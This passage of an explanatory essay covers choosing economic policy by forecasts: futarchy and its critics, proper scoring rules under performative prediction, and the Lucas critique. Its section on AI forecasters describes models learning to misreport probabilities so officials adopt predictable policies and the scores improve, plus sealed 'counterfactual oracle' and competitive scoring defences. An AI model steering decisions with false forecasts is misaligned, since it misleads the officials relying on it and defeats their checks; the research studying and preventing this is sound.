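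This correction needs a good measure of the state of the economy. Suppose officials still see the true state, but the forecasting model relies on a business survey that mislabels one year in five. In years the survey labels weak, recession follows 39% of the time with a stimulus and 25% of the time without one. In years it labels strong, the figures are 29% and 11%. The stimulus again looks harmful in both groups, even though the model has taken the economy into account. Officials also act on information that no dataset records, such as a call from the head of a bank in trouble. Neither more years of the same data nor a more powerful model trained on them would help, unless the data indirectly revealed the missing information.

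Adding more conditions has its own risks. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight considers forecasting whether a company should fire its chief executive by asking separately about cases with and without a recession. Dynomight dislikes the idea because the conditions would have to cover everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision affects. For example, if a stimulus prevents recessions by keeping people in work, comparing only years with the same unemployment *after* the stimulus would hide much of its benefit. The conditions should therefore describe the economy as it was when officials made the decision.

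### Choosing policies by betting on them

The economist Robin Hanson wants governments and companies to take advice from betting markets that forecast the outcome of each option. He first posted the idea in April 1996, according to *My Best Idea* (2026), and calls its use in government futarchy. To decide on a stimulus, officials would open two markets in contracts that pay $1 if there is a recession. Traders in one market would get their money back if the government doesn't stimulate, and traders in the other would get it back if it does. If contracts trade at 40 cents with a stimulus and 60 cents without, the lower price is a reason to stimulate, because it implies that a recession is less likely.

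Markets that forecast the outcome of each policy option are attractive because people with scattered knowledge can profit by revealing it. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, Hanson suggested forecasting unemployment both if the Federal Reserve raises rates and if it does not. In a 2014 conversation, published as notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he imagined an aid organisation choosing between water projects based on how much traders expect each to reduce deaths.

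Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that such prices are conditional forecasts, and that a decision needs causal ones. The blogger Anders_H had already made the general point in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the stimulus example, traders who can't tell whether the year is weak, but know that officials can, should pay 36.5 cents for the contract with a stimulus and 15 cents for the one without. A trader who offered to sell the contract with a stimulus at the causal figure of 22.5 cents would lose money.

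In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that this can happen but argues that it arises only when the decision uses information that the prices don't yet reflect. He proposes publishing what officials know, or letting them trade, and clearly announcing the moment of decision. This works in the stimulus example, where the prices move to 40 and 60 cents if officials announce before trading closes that the year is weak. Hanson also thinks the problem is rare, because most variations on his worst-case example, about keeping or dismissing a chief executive, don't produce it. That seems optimistic for governments, which routinely use stimulus when the economy is weak and raise interest rates when they expect inflation.

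Dynomight replies that prices can still mislead when everyone agrees in advance to follow them. For example, traders might bet on whether each of two coins will land heads, with the organiser flipping whichever coin has the higher price and refunding bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice now. But if traders expect to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay more for it than for coin A, because they win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back.

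A user of Manifold tried this with play money, revealing coin B a day before the close, and coin B's price went to around 90%. Choosing coin B over coin A at that stage would be worse by only one percentage point. Under the same rules, though, traders would also overprice coin B against an 85% coin, and choosing it would then be worse by 26 points. The Manifold article calls the set-up artificial because real policies don't come with exactly known odds and a scheduled revelation. Dynomight concedes that the prices were correct by the time the market closed, but adds that a random closing time could keep them distorted to the end. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that in both versions traders set prices before information arrives that then sways the decision, and that organisers can avoid this order of events. If they don't know when they will decide, he would have them open a market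 just before each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options.

One reader of Dynomight's post added that the distortion fades for an option that is about to win, because its buyers can no longer expect a refund. If so, the top of the ranking may be more reliable than the prices. But when Dynomight asked whether prices would converge on causal forecasts, Hanson answered that they would converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate. In the stimulus example without an announcement, the estimates that win bets are 36.5% and 15%, and a government that followed them would make recessions more common.

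Changing the payouts can't solve this in general. Dynomight proves this for markets in which the organiser cancels all bets if the price ends up too low. Suppose two traders agree about everything that would happen if the bets stood, but disagree about how the policy would turn out in cases where the organiser cancels them. Both expect the same payoff from any bet, under any payout rule, so their bets can't reveal the disagreement.

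*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* raises a different objection to Hanson's remedy, using a stimulus as an example. No official has inside information, but each trader has a rough idea of whether a crisis is coming. If traders believe that the market will approve a stimulus only when they collectively expect a crisis, they will treat approval as a sign of one. The prices of contracts that depend on approval then reflect a worse economy, and the government may reject a stimulus that would have helped. By the same reasoning, a market might approve an enormous bronze bull in Times Square, because traders would expect only a prosperous country to waste money on one.

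The essay shows that such a belief could sustain itself once traders held it, but not that they would adopt it, and they could equally well settle on the opposite belief. The evidence is thin, as the essay acknowledges. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them, and the features with low and middling prices did worse than their prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only promising features. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers, and the researchers who studied the markets thought Ford might have cancelled the bets on them, so the missing tests could explain the result instead.

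Making some decisions at random would separate the policy from its usual causes. Hanson proposes randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise have approved. In the stimulus example, this alone would raise the no-stimulus forecast only from 15% to 17%, because the few random rejections would be mixed in with many ordinary strong years. A reader of his post asked whether bets would need to count only when the decision was random. If bets on "no stimulus" counted only after random rejections, the price would be 55 cents, against 36.5 cents with a stimulus. This comparison shows the stimulus's causal effect in the years when officials would have stimulated, because nine in ten of those years are weak whether or not the stimulus is randomly rejected.

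This would require the government to withhold a useful stimulus one time in twenty, raising the risk of recession in those years by about 0.9 percentage points on average. Markets that rarely pay out may also be cheap to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a contractor who bets on its own bid in a market where bets stand only 1% of the time but officials usually follow the prices anyway. Under the essay's assumptions, the contractor could risk up to about 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit.

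Decision markets are still rare. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026) counts 22 crypto organisations that use them, with a combined $50.5 million. The argument about decision markets applies equally to an AI system trained on historical records, because the records contain the same mix of a policy's effects and the reasons for adopting it.

### Writing the question

A well-posed question specifies five things. For a stimulus they might look like this:

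| Part | Example | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Parliament approves a payment of £500 to every household by 31 March 2027 | "A stimulus", which could be of any size or kind |
| Outcome measure | GDP falls in two consecutive quarters, according to the statistics office's first estimates | "A downturn", or GDP figures without saying which revision counts |
| Date | Both quarters fall between July 2027 and June 2028 | A period that begins before the payment could have any effect |
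| Assumed conditions | The economy is as official data described it on 1 March 2027, and the central bank is free to respond | Fixing something that the payment would change |
| Comparison | Parliament rejects the payment and leaves existing tax and spending plans in place | "No action", which might include some other stimulus |

The central bank appears among the conditions because it might raise interest rates in response to the payment. A forecaster who assumed fixed rates would then overstate how much the payment reduces the risk of recession.

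The wording should also make clear whether the question is conditional or causal. "What is the chance of recession if Parliament approves the payment?" is conditional. A sensible forecaster will take approval as a hint that ministers have seen worrying figures, and will raise the risk a little. To get a causal answer, an official can ask the forecaster to imagine that Parliament decides by tossing a coin on 31 March, and to give the chance of recession for each result. Because the result of the toss is unrelated to the state of the economy, the difference between the two answers is the forecaster's estimate of the payment's effect. Officials need to test whether an AI system reasons differently when the question mentions a coin.

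Both forecasts are worth asking for. If the forecaster gives 44% when Parliament approves the payment by an ordinary vote and 40% when a coin toss decides it, the four-point gap is how much the forecaster treats Parliament's approval as a sign of trouble. If Parliament then approves the payment by an ordinary vote, the 44% can be scored against the outcome, but the 40% can't, because nobody tossed the coin.

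## Scoring a forecaster when only one policy is tried

A forecaster may give one probability of recession with a stimulus and another without it, but we can score only the one for the option Parliament chooses. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has a reason to care what Parliament chooses. Similarly, a forecaster whose published probability can shift the economy has a reason to care which way it shifts. In both cases, lying can give the forecaster a better expected score, even under scoring rules that normally reward honesty most.

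A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot raise their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if misreporting lowers their expected score. The difference matters because paying a flat $5 for any forecast is proper but gives nobody a reason to be accurate, as Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers use it to train language models to predict text.

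Both scores lose this property if the forecast can affect the outcome. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the Brier score in two. If a forecaster reports *f* and the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Here (*f* − *p*)² is the forecaster's error, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew *p* exactly. That uncertainty is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 10% or a 90% chance, and zero when the outcome is certain. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the error, but one who can influence events can also improve the score by making the outcome easier to predict.

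### When a false forecast scores better

In the recession example, where a forecast of *f* makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.6*f*, the correct forecast of 25% scores 0.1875 and the false forecast of 0 scores 0.10. The false forecast adds 0.01 to the score for its error, but it also calms firms, which cuts the part of the score due to uncertainty from 0.1875 to 0.09.

A different scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper rule can fail this way. For any such rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some public reaction that makes that probability the only correct forecast but gives a false report a better expected score. The reaction can be mild, with a slope below 1, as in the recession example.

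They also show that such failures are typical. If the public's reaction were drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the chance that a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 was also correct would be zero. The Brier score squares the error, so a tiny misreport adds almost no error, but it changes the uncertainty roughly in proportion to its size. Some small misreport will therefore nearly always improve the score, except when the correct forecast is exactly 50% or the public doesn't react to small changes in the forecast.

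The lie may be small, though. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring report misses the true probability by at most the slope of the reaction times the report's distance from 50%. If the slope in the recession example were 0.05 instead of 0.6, a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 8.3% when the true chance was 10.4%, a difference few governments would notice. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and random reactions, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. But they chose the reactions for mathematical convenience, so the simulation doesn't show how far a real finance ministry's forecast would differ from the true probability.

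For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that keeps the lie as small as anyone likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But they prove that every rule with this guarantee has very uneven stakes. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near a half. For questions with three or more outcomes, such as whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3% or above 3%, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

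*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. In its model, which includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the analysis covers only yes-or-no questions and particular forms of reaction to the forecast.

When several forecasts would be correct, the score can still favour a harmful one. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts tie for the best expected Brier score, so the system is not rewarded for choosing the forecast that the bank would probably survive over the one that would probably lead it to fail.

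### Lying about the policy that nobody tries

Asking for a separate forecast under each policy can stop the forecast from influencing each probability, but it can still influence which policy officials choose. Suppose policy A has a 60% chance of success, policy B has a 10% chance, and officials adopt whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads them to A and expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. A forecaster who reports B accurately but gives A only a 5% chance leads them to B and expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

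Nobody tries A, so the lie about it is never discovered. Over a hundred such decisions, the honest forecaster would have helped the government to about 60 successes and the liar to about 10. The liar would still rank higher by average Brier score, and would have perfect calibration, since the 10% forecasts for B would come true about 10% of the time.

Symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike instead of favouring the ones officials want, cannot fix this if officials always choose the option that a single forecaster rates best. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, under this condition, no such rule both rewards honesty about the best option and ensures that officials choose it (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*). A symmetric rule treats a policy that succeeds 10% of the time just like one that succeeds 90% of the time, because they are equally predictable.

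Betting markets on each policy have the same weakness. In Chen and colleagues' example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market gives the better chance of profit. The market currently puts that chance at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast, under a version of the Brier score. If the trader is honest, the company picks wind, where there was nothing to correct, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader corrects solar but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction, despite believing that wind is the better investment.

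Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result, which applies even when a forecast can affect the outcome only through the policy. If nothing limits how officials turn forecasts into decisions, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even for the policy that officials adopt. If B is cheap, for example, officials might adopt it whenever its forecast chance of success is at least 20%. A forecaster who raises B's forecast from an honest 10% to 20% then gets B adopted, and expects a score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 instead of 0.24. The forecaster's average score would look excellent, but a calibration check would eventually reveal the problem, because policies given a 20% chance of success would succeed only half that often.

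### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Chen and colleagues solve this by having officials choose at random, with known probabilities, and divide each score by the probability of the option they took. For example, officials might take the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5%. If the forecaster is honest, officials choose A 95% of the time, with an average score of 0.24 ÷ 0.95, and B 5% of the time, with an average score of 0.09 ÷ 0.05. The probabilities cancel, so the expected total is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

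A forecaster who gives A a 5% chance makes B the usual choice. But when officials do take A, the forecast is wrong by 55 points, and its expected Brier score is 0.55² + 0.24 = 0.5425. Dividing by the 5% chance of taking A gives this rare error its full weight, so the expected total is 0.5425 + 0.09 = 0.6325. The honest forecast now scores much better, and a split of 60 to 40 or 99 to 1 would give the same totals. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to the unlikely ones, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

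The guarantee holds only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including options that officials consider terrible. In the example, a 5% chance of taking B lowers the overall success rate from 60% to 57.5%, which might be acceptable in return for honest advice. But few ministers would accept even a 1% chance of a policy that could cause a banking crisis. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad enough option, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Boeken and colleagues think it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weights exists when officials have to infer those probabilities from past decisions.

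Officials can set the odds after reading the forecasts, so long as forecasters believe that every option has a chance of being chosen. But if A has only a 5% chance at each decision, there is a 51% chance that officials won't take it in 13 decisions, and a liar would probably have the better record throughout. Hudson points out that smaller probabilities also mean an AI system needs more data in training.

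Random choice is easiest to defend when a government is trying a programme in many places, because a pilot or staggered rollout can randomise the order in which places receive it without leaving the national decision to chance.

### Paying for something other than accuracy

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the officials' choice deterministic and give the forecaster shares in the outcome. If a share pays $1 when the chosen policy succeeds, it is worth 60 cents to the forecaster under A and 10 cents under B, so the forecaster wants the same policy as the government. Officials can also learn how likely the forecaster thinks A is to succeed by offering a few shares at every price between zero and $1. A forecaster who gives A a 60% chance will buy only the shares that cost less than 60 cents.

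However, this payment can draw out only the recommendation and its expected value. For example, one stimulus might always add 1% to GDP, while another adds 2% nine times in ten and subtracts 8% otherwise. Both add 1% on average. Officials would surely want to know which kind they were adopting, but if the outcome's value is simply the change in GDP, the forecaster has no financial reason to tell them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rewarding accuracy about anything beyond the average spoils the incentive to recommend the best policy, because the forecaster would favour policies whose results are easy to predict.

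Officials must also put a number on every outcome, which is hard when a policy trades jobs against inflation. The forecaster gains whenever that number goes up, whatever the reason. Hudson warns that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the decision-maker values, or their ability to report it honestly. For example, a forecaster who is paid more when the unemployment rate falls would gain if a minister narrowed the definition of unemployment. With several forecasters, Oesterheld and Conitzer's results also rule out short-selling, which would let a forecaster profit if the project went badly.

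This method works for recommending policies, but not for publishing a single forecast that affects the outcome directly. In the recession example, a forecaster who earned a bonus for every year without a recession would publish the false forecast of 0.

Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy can produce an honest probability as well as a good recommendation. The bonus must be smaller than the smallest gap in expected value between any two options, so that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse one. In the example, success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the gap between A and B is 0.5. If the bonus is at most 0.4 and shrinks as the Brier score rises, the forecaster can expect 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.904 from honesty and 0.1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.464 from lying to get B adopted. Officials need to know a lower limit for the gap in advance, but its size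 is much of what they wanted to find out. If two policies might differ by only one percentage point, the bonus has to be below 0.01, which may be too small to motivate a forecaster.

Another option is to divide the work between two forecasters. One recommends a policy and earns shares in the outcome, while the other predicts the result of that policy and earns an ordinary accuracy score. If officials follow the recommendation whatever the predictor says, the predictor can't steer them towards a policy whose result is easier to predict.

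Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to score only the error, (*f* − *p*)², and ignore the uncertainty. A forecaster then gains nothing by making events more predictable. The correct recession forecast of 25% has an error of zero, while the false forecast of 0 has an error of 0.01, so the honest forecast scores better. In the example with policies A and B, the honest forecaster and the liar would both score zero, because each is right about the policy that officials adopt. The forecaster therefore has no incentive either to lie or to be honest about A.

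Nobody knows *p*, so officials have to estimate the error from several outcomes of the same policy under the same forecast. Say the forecast is a 60% chance of success in each town, ten towns adopt the policy and seven succeed. The squared gap between 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.01, but some of that gap is probably due to luck. Boeken and colleagues' formula allows for luck by subtracting 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 9, or about 0.023, which leaves −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average.

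The method needs at least two outcomes for each option, because with only one the formula divides by zero. A job-training scheme in 40 towns could easily meet this requirement. A national stimulus could meet it only if officials treated stimuli in different years as repeats of the same experiment, even though the economy is rarely in the same state each time.

### Rivals and sealed forecasts

Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's result is their accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. When two forecasters forecast the same event, both face the same uncertainty, so subtracting one score from the other cancels that uncertainty and leaves only the difference in their errors. Neither can gain by steering officials towards a predictable policy, because the other's accuracy score would rise just as much.

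In the A and B example, if two forecasters both honestly say 60% for A, officials adopt it and each forecaster gets a net score of zero. If both say 5%, officials adopt B and both forecasters still get zero. But either forecaster could say 60% instead. If officials go by the most favourable forecast for each policy, they will then adopt A, and the honest forecaster will beat the other by an average of 0.3025 points, so the joint lie is unstable. Hudson proves that under these rules, all forecasters tell the truth about the best policy in every stable outcome, and officials choose that policy. Among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that, so a ministry is unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

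The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption about the effects of a stimulus. A forecaster who mistakenly gave B a 90% chance would lose badly to an honest rival, but only after officials had followed the most favourable forecast and adopted B. Averaging the two forecasts is safer here because it would give B 50% and A 60%, so officials would still choose A. Hudson shows that averaging also works in theory with two forecasters whose clients have fairly standard preferences. With three or more forecasters, several may have to act together to correct a shared lie.

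Shared mistakes are a more practical worry. If two copies of one AI model were both wrong about A by 30 points, each would get a net score of zero, the same as if both were right. For real competition, a government would presumably need models from different developers, and even those may have been trained on much the same text.

Hudson's method also makes it practical to compare hundreds of precisely defined policies. Officials might want to do this because a forecast can influence the details of a vaguely defined policy. They could find the best of 1,000 policies in about ten rounds by repeatedly splitting the list in half, asking for forecasts about each half and keeping the better one. With several forecasters, officials can also choose at random among only the policies they would be willing to adopt, and still give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about those policies.

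Competition works much less well if the rivals give recommendations instead of probabilities. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that decides and an opposition that recommends. One side is better informed, and the public sees only the results of the government's choices. The public scores each decision and judges the two sides by the average. If both sides announce their choices at the same time, a scoring rule can eventually identify the better-informed side. With two options, the rule adds the value of the outcome to the government's score when the opposition agreed with its choice and subtracts that value when the opposition disagreed.

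Unfortunately, this makes the government choose worse policies. Suppose everybody knows that one policy is worth 9 and the other is worth 1. The opposition wants to disagree with the government, above all when the stakes are high, so the government has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium it picks the better policy only one time in ten. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the benefit the government could have achieved, and tossing a coin would already guarantee half.

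If one side speaks after hearing the other, as oppositions usually do, no such test can reliably identify the better-informed side. An exception is when the choice is between a safe option and a risky project, and the adviser speaks first. If the government goes first and chooses the safe option, an adviser who knows that the project would have succeeded can never prove it. All of these results assume that both sides care only about winning the comparison, which Babichenko calls an extreme perspective. Even so, they are a good reason to ask rival advisers for written probabilities before the government decides.

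A sealed forecast avoids the problem of influence more directly. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this approach as having the system predict worlds it can't influence. A finance ministry could seal a random tenth of its recession forecasts until the outcome was known and score only those. The forecaster wouldn't know which ones were sealed, so it would have to treat every forecast as if it might be.

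In the recession example, the best report would then be 10%, the true chance when nobody sees a forecast. This is honest, but it probably doesn't answer the question readers have in mind, because when the ministry publishes 10%, some firms get scared and the true chance rises to 16%. The system is also slow to evaluate, since ten years of quarterly forecasts would produce only about four scores.

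Sealing would also stop a forecaster from steering officials towards policy B, because officials would choose without seeing any forecast that was going to be scored. But if they still used stimulus mainly when the economy was weak, the best-scoring forecasts could make a helpful stimulus look harmful.

### Whether an AI system would learn to steer

The impossibility results describe the forecast with the best expected score, but they don't show that an AI system would find it. Whether it would depends on how developers train the system, especially on whether training ever rewards a forecast for changing the outcome.

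In ordinary training, a developer treats a set of outcomes as fixed and adjusts the model to predict them better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this process leads to honest forecasts even when each version of the model affects the next set of outcomes. In the recession example, repeated revision moved the forecast from 10% towards 25%. This training doesn't steer the model towards a forecast of 0%, even though that would have scored better, because no step compares the economy after one forecast with the economy after another.

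A different training process could produce a model that tells the better-scoring lie. For example, a developer might publish forecasts from many versions of a model in similar towns, wait for the outcomes and keep the versions with the best scores. If each town responded as the economy does in the recession example, the developer would keep the versions that falsely forecast 0. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to influence people.

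Hudson tested what happens when training does reward influence, using a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better forecasts. Hudson let the training process take account of how each forecast changed the decision. The models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but after some early progress their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Both measures kept improving for models trained under zero-sum competition. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it, and did so faster than removing the reward for influence, provided the competing forecasts differed.

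The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to steer and that competition can prevent it, at least in a world this simple. Hudson deliberately built in the incentive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces steering.

Hudson suggests four ways the incentive might arise without anyone building it in, though these are still conjecture. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might select models by their scores. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it had information that its forecasts could affect events. Or future developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment. Hudson and others take the worst case very seriously because, they argue, a world without people would be easier to predict.

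Selection by the market is probably the easiest of these for a government to imagine. If ministries renewed contracts with whichever supplier had the best Brier score on adopted policies, they would favour models that made officials choose predictable policies. Their purchasing would reward the wrong models even if every model came from ordinary training and the differences between them were accidental.

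A ministry can ask a supplier whether the model's training scores came from events that were already over or from live decisions by people who had read its forecasts. The model could have improved its score by influencing live decisions, but not events that were already over. If live decisions were used, the ministry should also ask how the supplier scored forecasts for policies that nobody adopted.

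## Checking whether a model still holds after policy changes

A forecaster with every reason to be honest can still mislead a government, because it learned about the economy from years when policy was different. People plan around current policy. When the policy changes, their plans may change too, but a model fitted to the earlier years will keep forecasting the old behaviour.

Economists call this the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to whether it can compare policies. This problem differs from that of performative forecasts, because the policy change would break the model even if no one had seen the forecast.

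### A trade-off that disappears

Suppose that inflation in some country always equals expected inflation plus 0.5 × (5 − unemployment), all in percent. When unemployment is below 5%, employers have to compete for workers, so wages and prices rise faster than people expected. Economists call a relationship like this a Phillips curve. Suppose also that for twenty years unemployment has varied between 4% and 6%, inflation has stayed between 1.5% and 2.5%, and everyone has expected 2% inflation.

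A model fitted to those years would give inflation as 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment, and the fit would be perfect. It implies that the government can cut unemployment to 3% and keep it there with inflation only one point higher. The government tries this, and in the first year inflation is 3%, as forecast. But expecting 2% made sense only while inflation averaged 2%. If people now expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, inflation reaches 4% in the second year and 5% in the third.

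| Year of the new policy | Original model's forecast | Forecast if staff correct for last year's error | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Staff who correct the model each year are never off by more than a percentage point, which might pass for a decent record. Lucas noted that forecasters of his day routinely made corrections like this. He thought this explained how their short-term forecasts could be good while their long-run comparisons of policies were meaningless. Undoing the policy, to bring inflation from 5% back to 2%, would also take about three years of 7% unemployment.

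The twenty years of data could not have shown beforehand whether the model would hold, because no government in those years had held unemployment at 3%. People might have gone on expecting 2% inflation, and then the model would have been right. Or they might have understood the policy at once and expected exactly the inflation it would cause. Expected and actual inflation would then be equal, which the equation allows only when unemployment is 5%, so the government couldn't have held unemployment at 3% at any rate of inflation.

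An experiment before the policy change wouldn't have helped much either. If this government had set unemployment at random each year, the model would have correctly estimated the effect of a one-point change lasting one year. It would still have been wrong about a permanent cut, because people respond differently to a policy they expect to last.

Lucas calculated how much the effect of a tax credit on business investment could depend on how long firms expect the credit to last. A credit they expect to be brief could raise investment about seven times as much as one they expect to be permanent, since firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Under more realistic assumptions, with the credit on for an average of one year and off for an average of five, the ratio was about 4.5. An economist who had measured the effect of one kind of credit could therefore be badly wrong about the effect of the other.

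Expectations can also alter the 0.5 in the Phillips curve. In Lucas's version, a seller who sees the price of their product rise can't tell whether demand for it has gone up or all prices are rising. The seller will mostly assume higher demand and produce more if overall prices have been steady, but will mostly assume inflation and keep production the same if they have been erratic. A government that keeps surprising people with bursts of demand makes prices more erratic, so it gets less output from each burst.

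### The Phillips curve in the 1970s

The economics bloggers arpitrage and Imas give the usual account of what happened next in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*. Policymakers in the 1960s and 1970s believed they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. They stimulated the economy when oil prices jumped, but workers who expected more inflation demanded higher wages, and countries ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas, writing at the time, observed that Phillips curves fitted to earlier data had roughly forecast the start of the inflation but had missed the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed, the same sequence as in the example above.

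How far policymakers had relied on the curve is less clear. Lucas complained that the case for sustained inflation, which rested entirely on model simulations, was being taken more seriously than it had been for decades, not that governments had acted on it. Keynesian economists, whose models he was attacking, tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour and mostly concluded that something else explained the 1970s. Higher oil prices are an obvious candidate. If they add two points to inflation at every level of unemployment, the chart looks the same as if expected inflation had risen by two points. The 1970s are therefore weaker evidence for the critique than the usual account suggests, although the logic of the critique doesn't depend on them.

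### Models built on preferences and technology

Lucas described the economy with an equation in which next year's conditions depend on this year's conditions, policy, chance and a set of parameters, θ, that describe how people behave. Policy follows a rule with its own parameters, λ. Forecasters compared policies by changing λ and holding θ fixed. Lucas argued that θ depends on λ, so they needed to estimate how θ changes with λ. In the example, θ includes the habit of expecting 2% inflation, which lasted only until λ changed.

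His followers tried to do this with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Economists start from what households want and what firms can produce, assuming that neither changes when the central bank changes its policy. They then work out how households and firms would behave under each policy, including what they would come to expect. Some of the models central banks use are very large, such as the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model, which has 230 variables.

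Parameters that are supposed to stay fixed also shift. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, estimated a standard DSGE model as if economists had been using it in the 1970s, and found shifts in parameters such as the strength of people's spending habits. After the monetary expansion early in that decade, the model would have behaved much like an old-style Phillips curve, so economists using it might have made the same mistake despite its better theory.

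*Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested whether small models of the US economy could fit the years before and after October 1979 with the same parameters. That month the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it ran monetary policy. Some of the models were backward-looking, meaning that they forecast from past inflation, output and interest rates. Others included people's expectations, as Lucas recommended.

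The backward-looking model passed. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one Estrella and Fuhrer found about 35% of the time. That probability was practically zero for the simplest forward-looking model and 0.15% for a more flexible version. So the test rejected the models designed to survive a change of policy, but not the kind of model Lucas argued against. However, when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming 1979, the probability for the backward-looking model fell to about 2%, so it failed too. And the simplest forward-looking model had fitted badly even before 1979.

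### What a passed test is worth

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how often a test of this kind would detect a real break. He simulated economies of forward-looking people, each for 240 quarters (60 years). Halfway through, he changed the central bank's rule by roughly as much as researchers think the Federal Reserve's rule had changed, and people in the simulation understood the new rule immediately. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data.

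He had built the economy so that that model's true parameters changed. The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. It detected the real change in 6% of histories in the median case and 15.8% in the most favourable case. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

Rudebusch concludes that the critique mattered little for the policy changes America had seen, and he has a good argument, since the parameters had barely moved. But the same figures mean that an evaluator with 60 years of data, who knows exactly when policy changed, would usually miss a real break, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model still holds after a policy change.

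His simulations may also have left out the change that mattered most. By some estimates, the Federal Reserve before 1979 raised interest rates by only about 0.8 points for each extra point of inflation, too little to control inflation. Rudebusch raised that figure to 1.1 because his method needs a stable economy. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) keeps the weak response in its simulations. There, the change of rule altered both the backward-looking model's parameters and the typical size of its errors, and the critique did matter once the test allowed for the change in errors.

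Rudebusch warns that a model that has held up through past policy changes may not suit a policy outside historical experience, and Estrella and Fuhrer, on the other side of the debate, say much the same. A backward-looking model seems reasonable for predicting what happens if the central bank moves rates about as it has before, but it is a poor tool for judging a policy nobody has tried.

### Building a new policy out of old surprises

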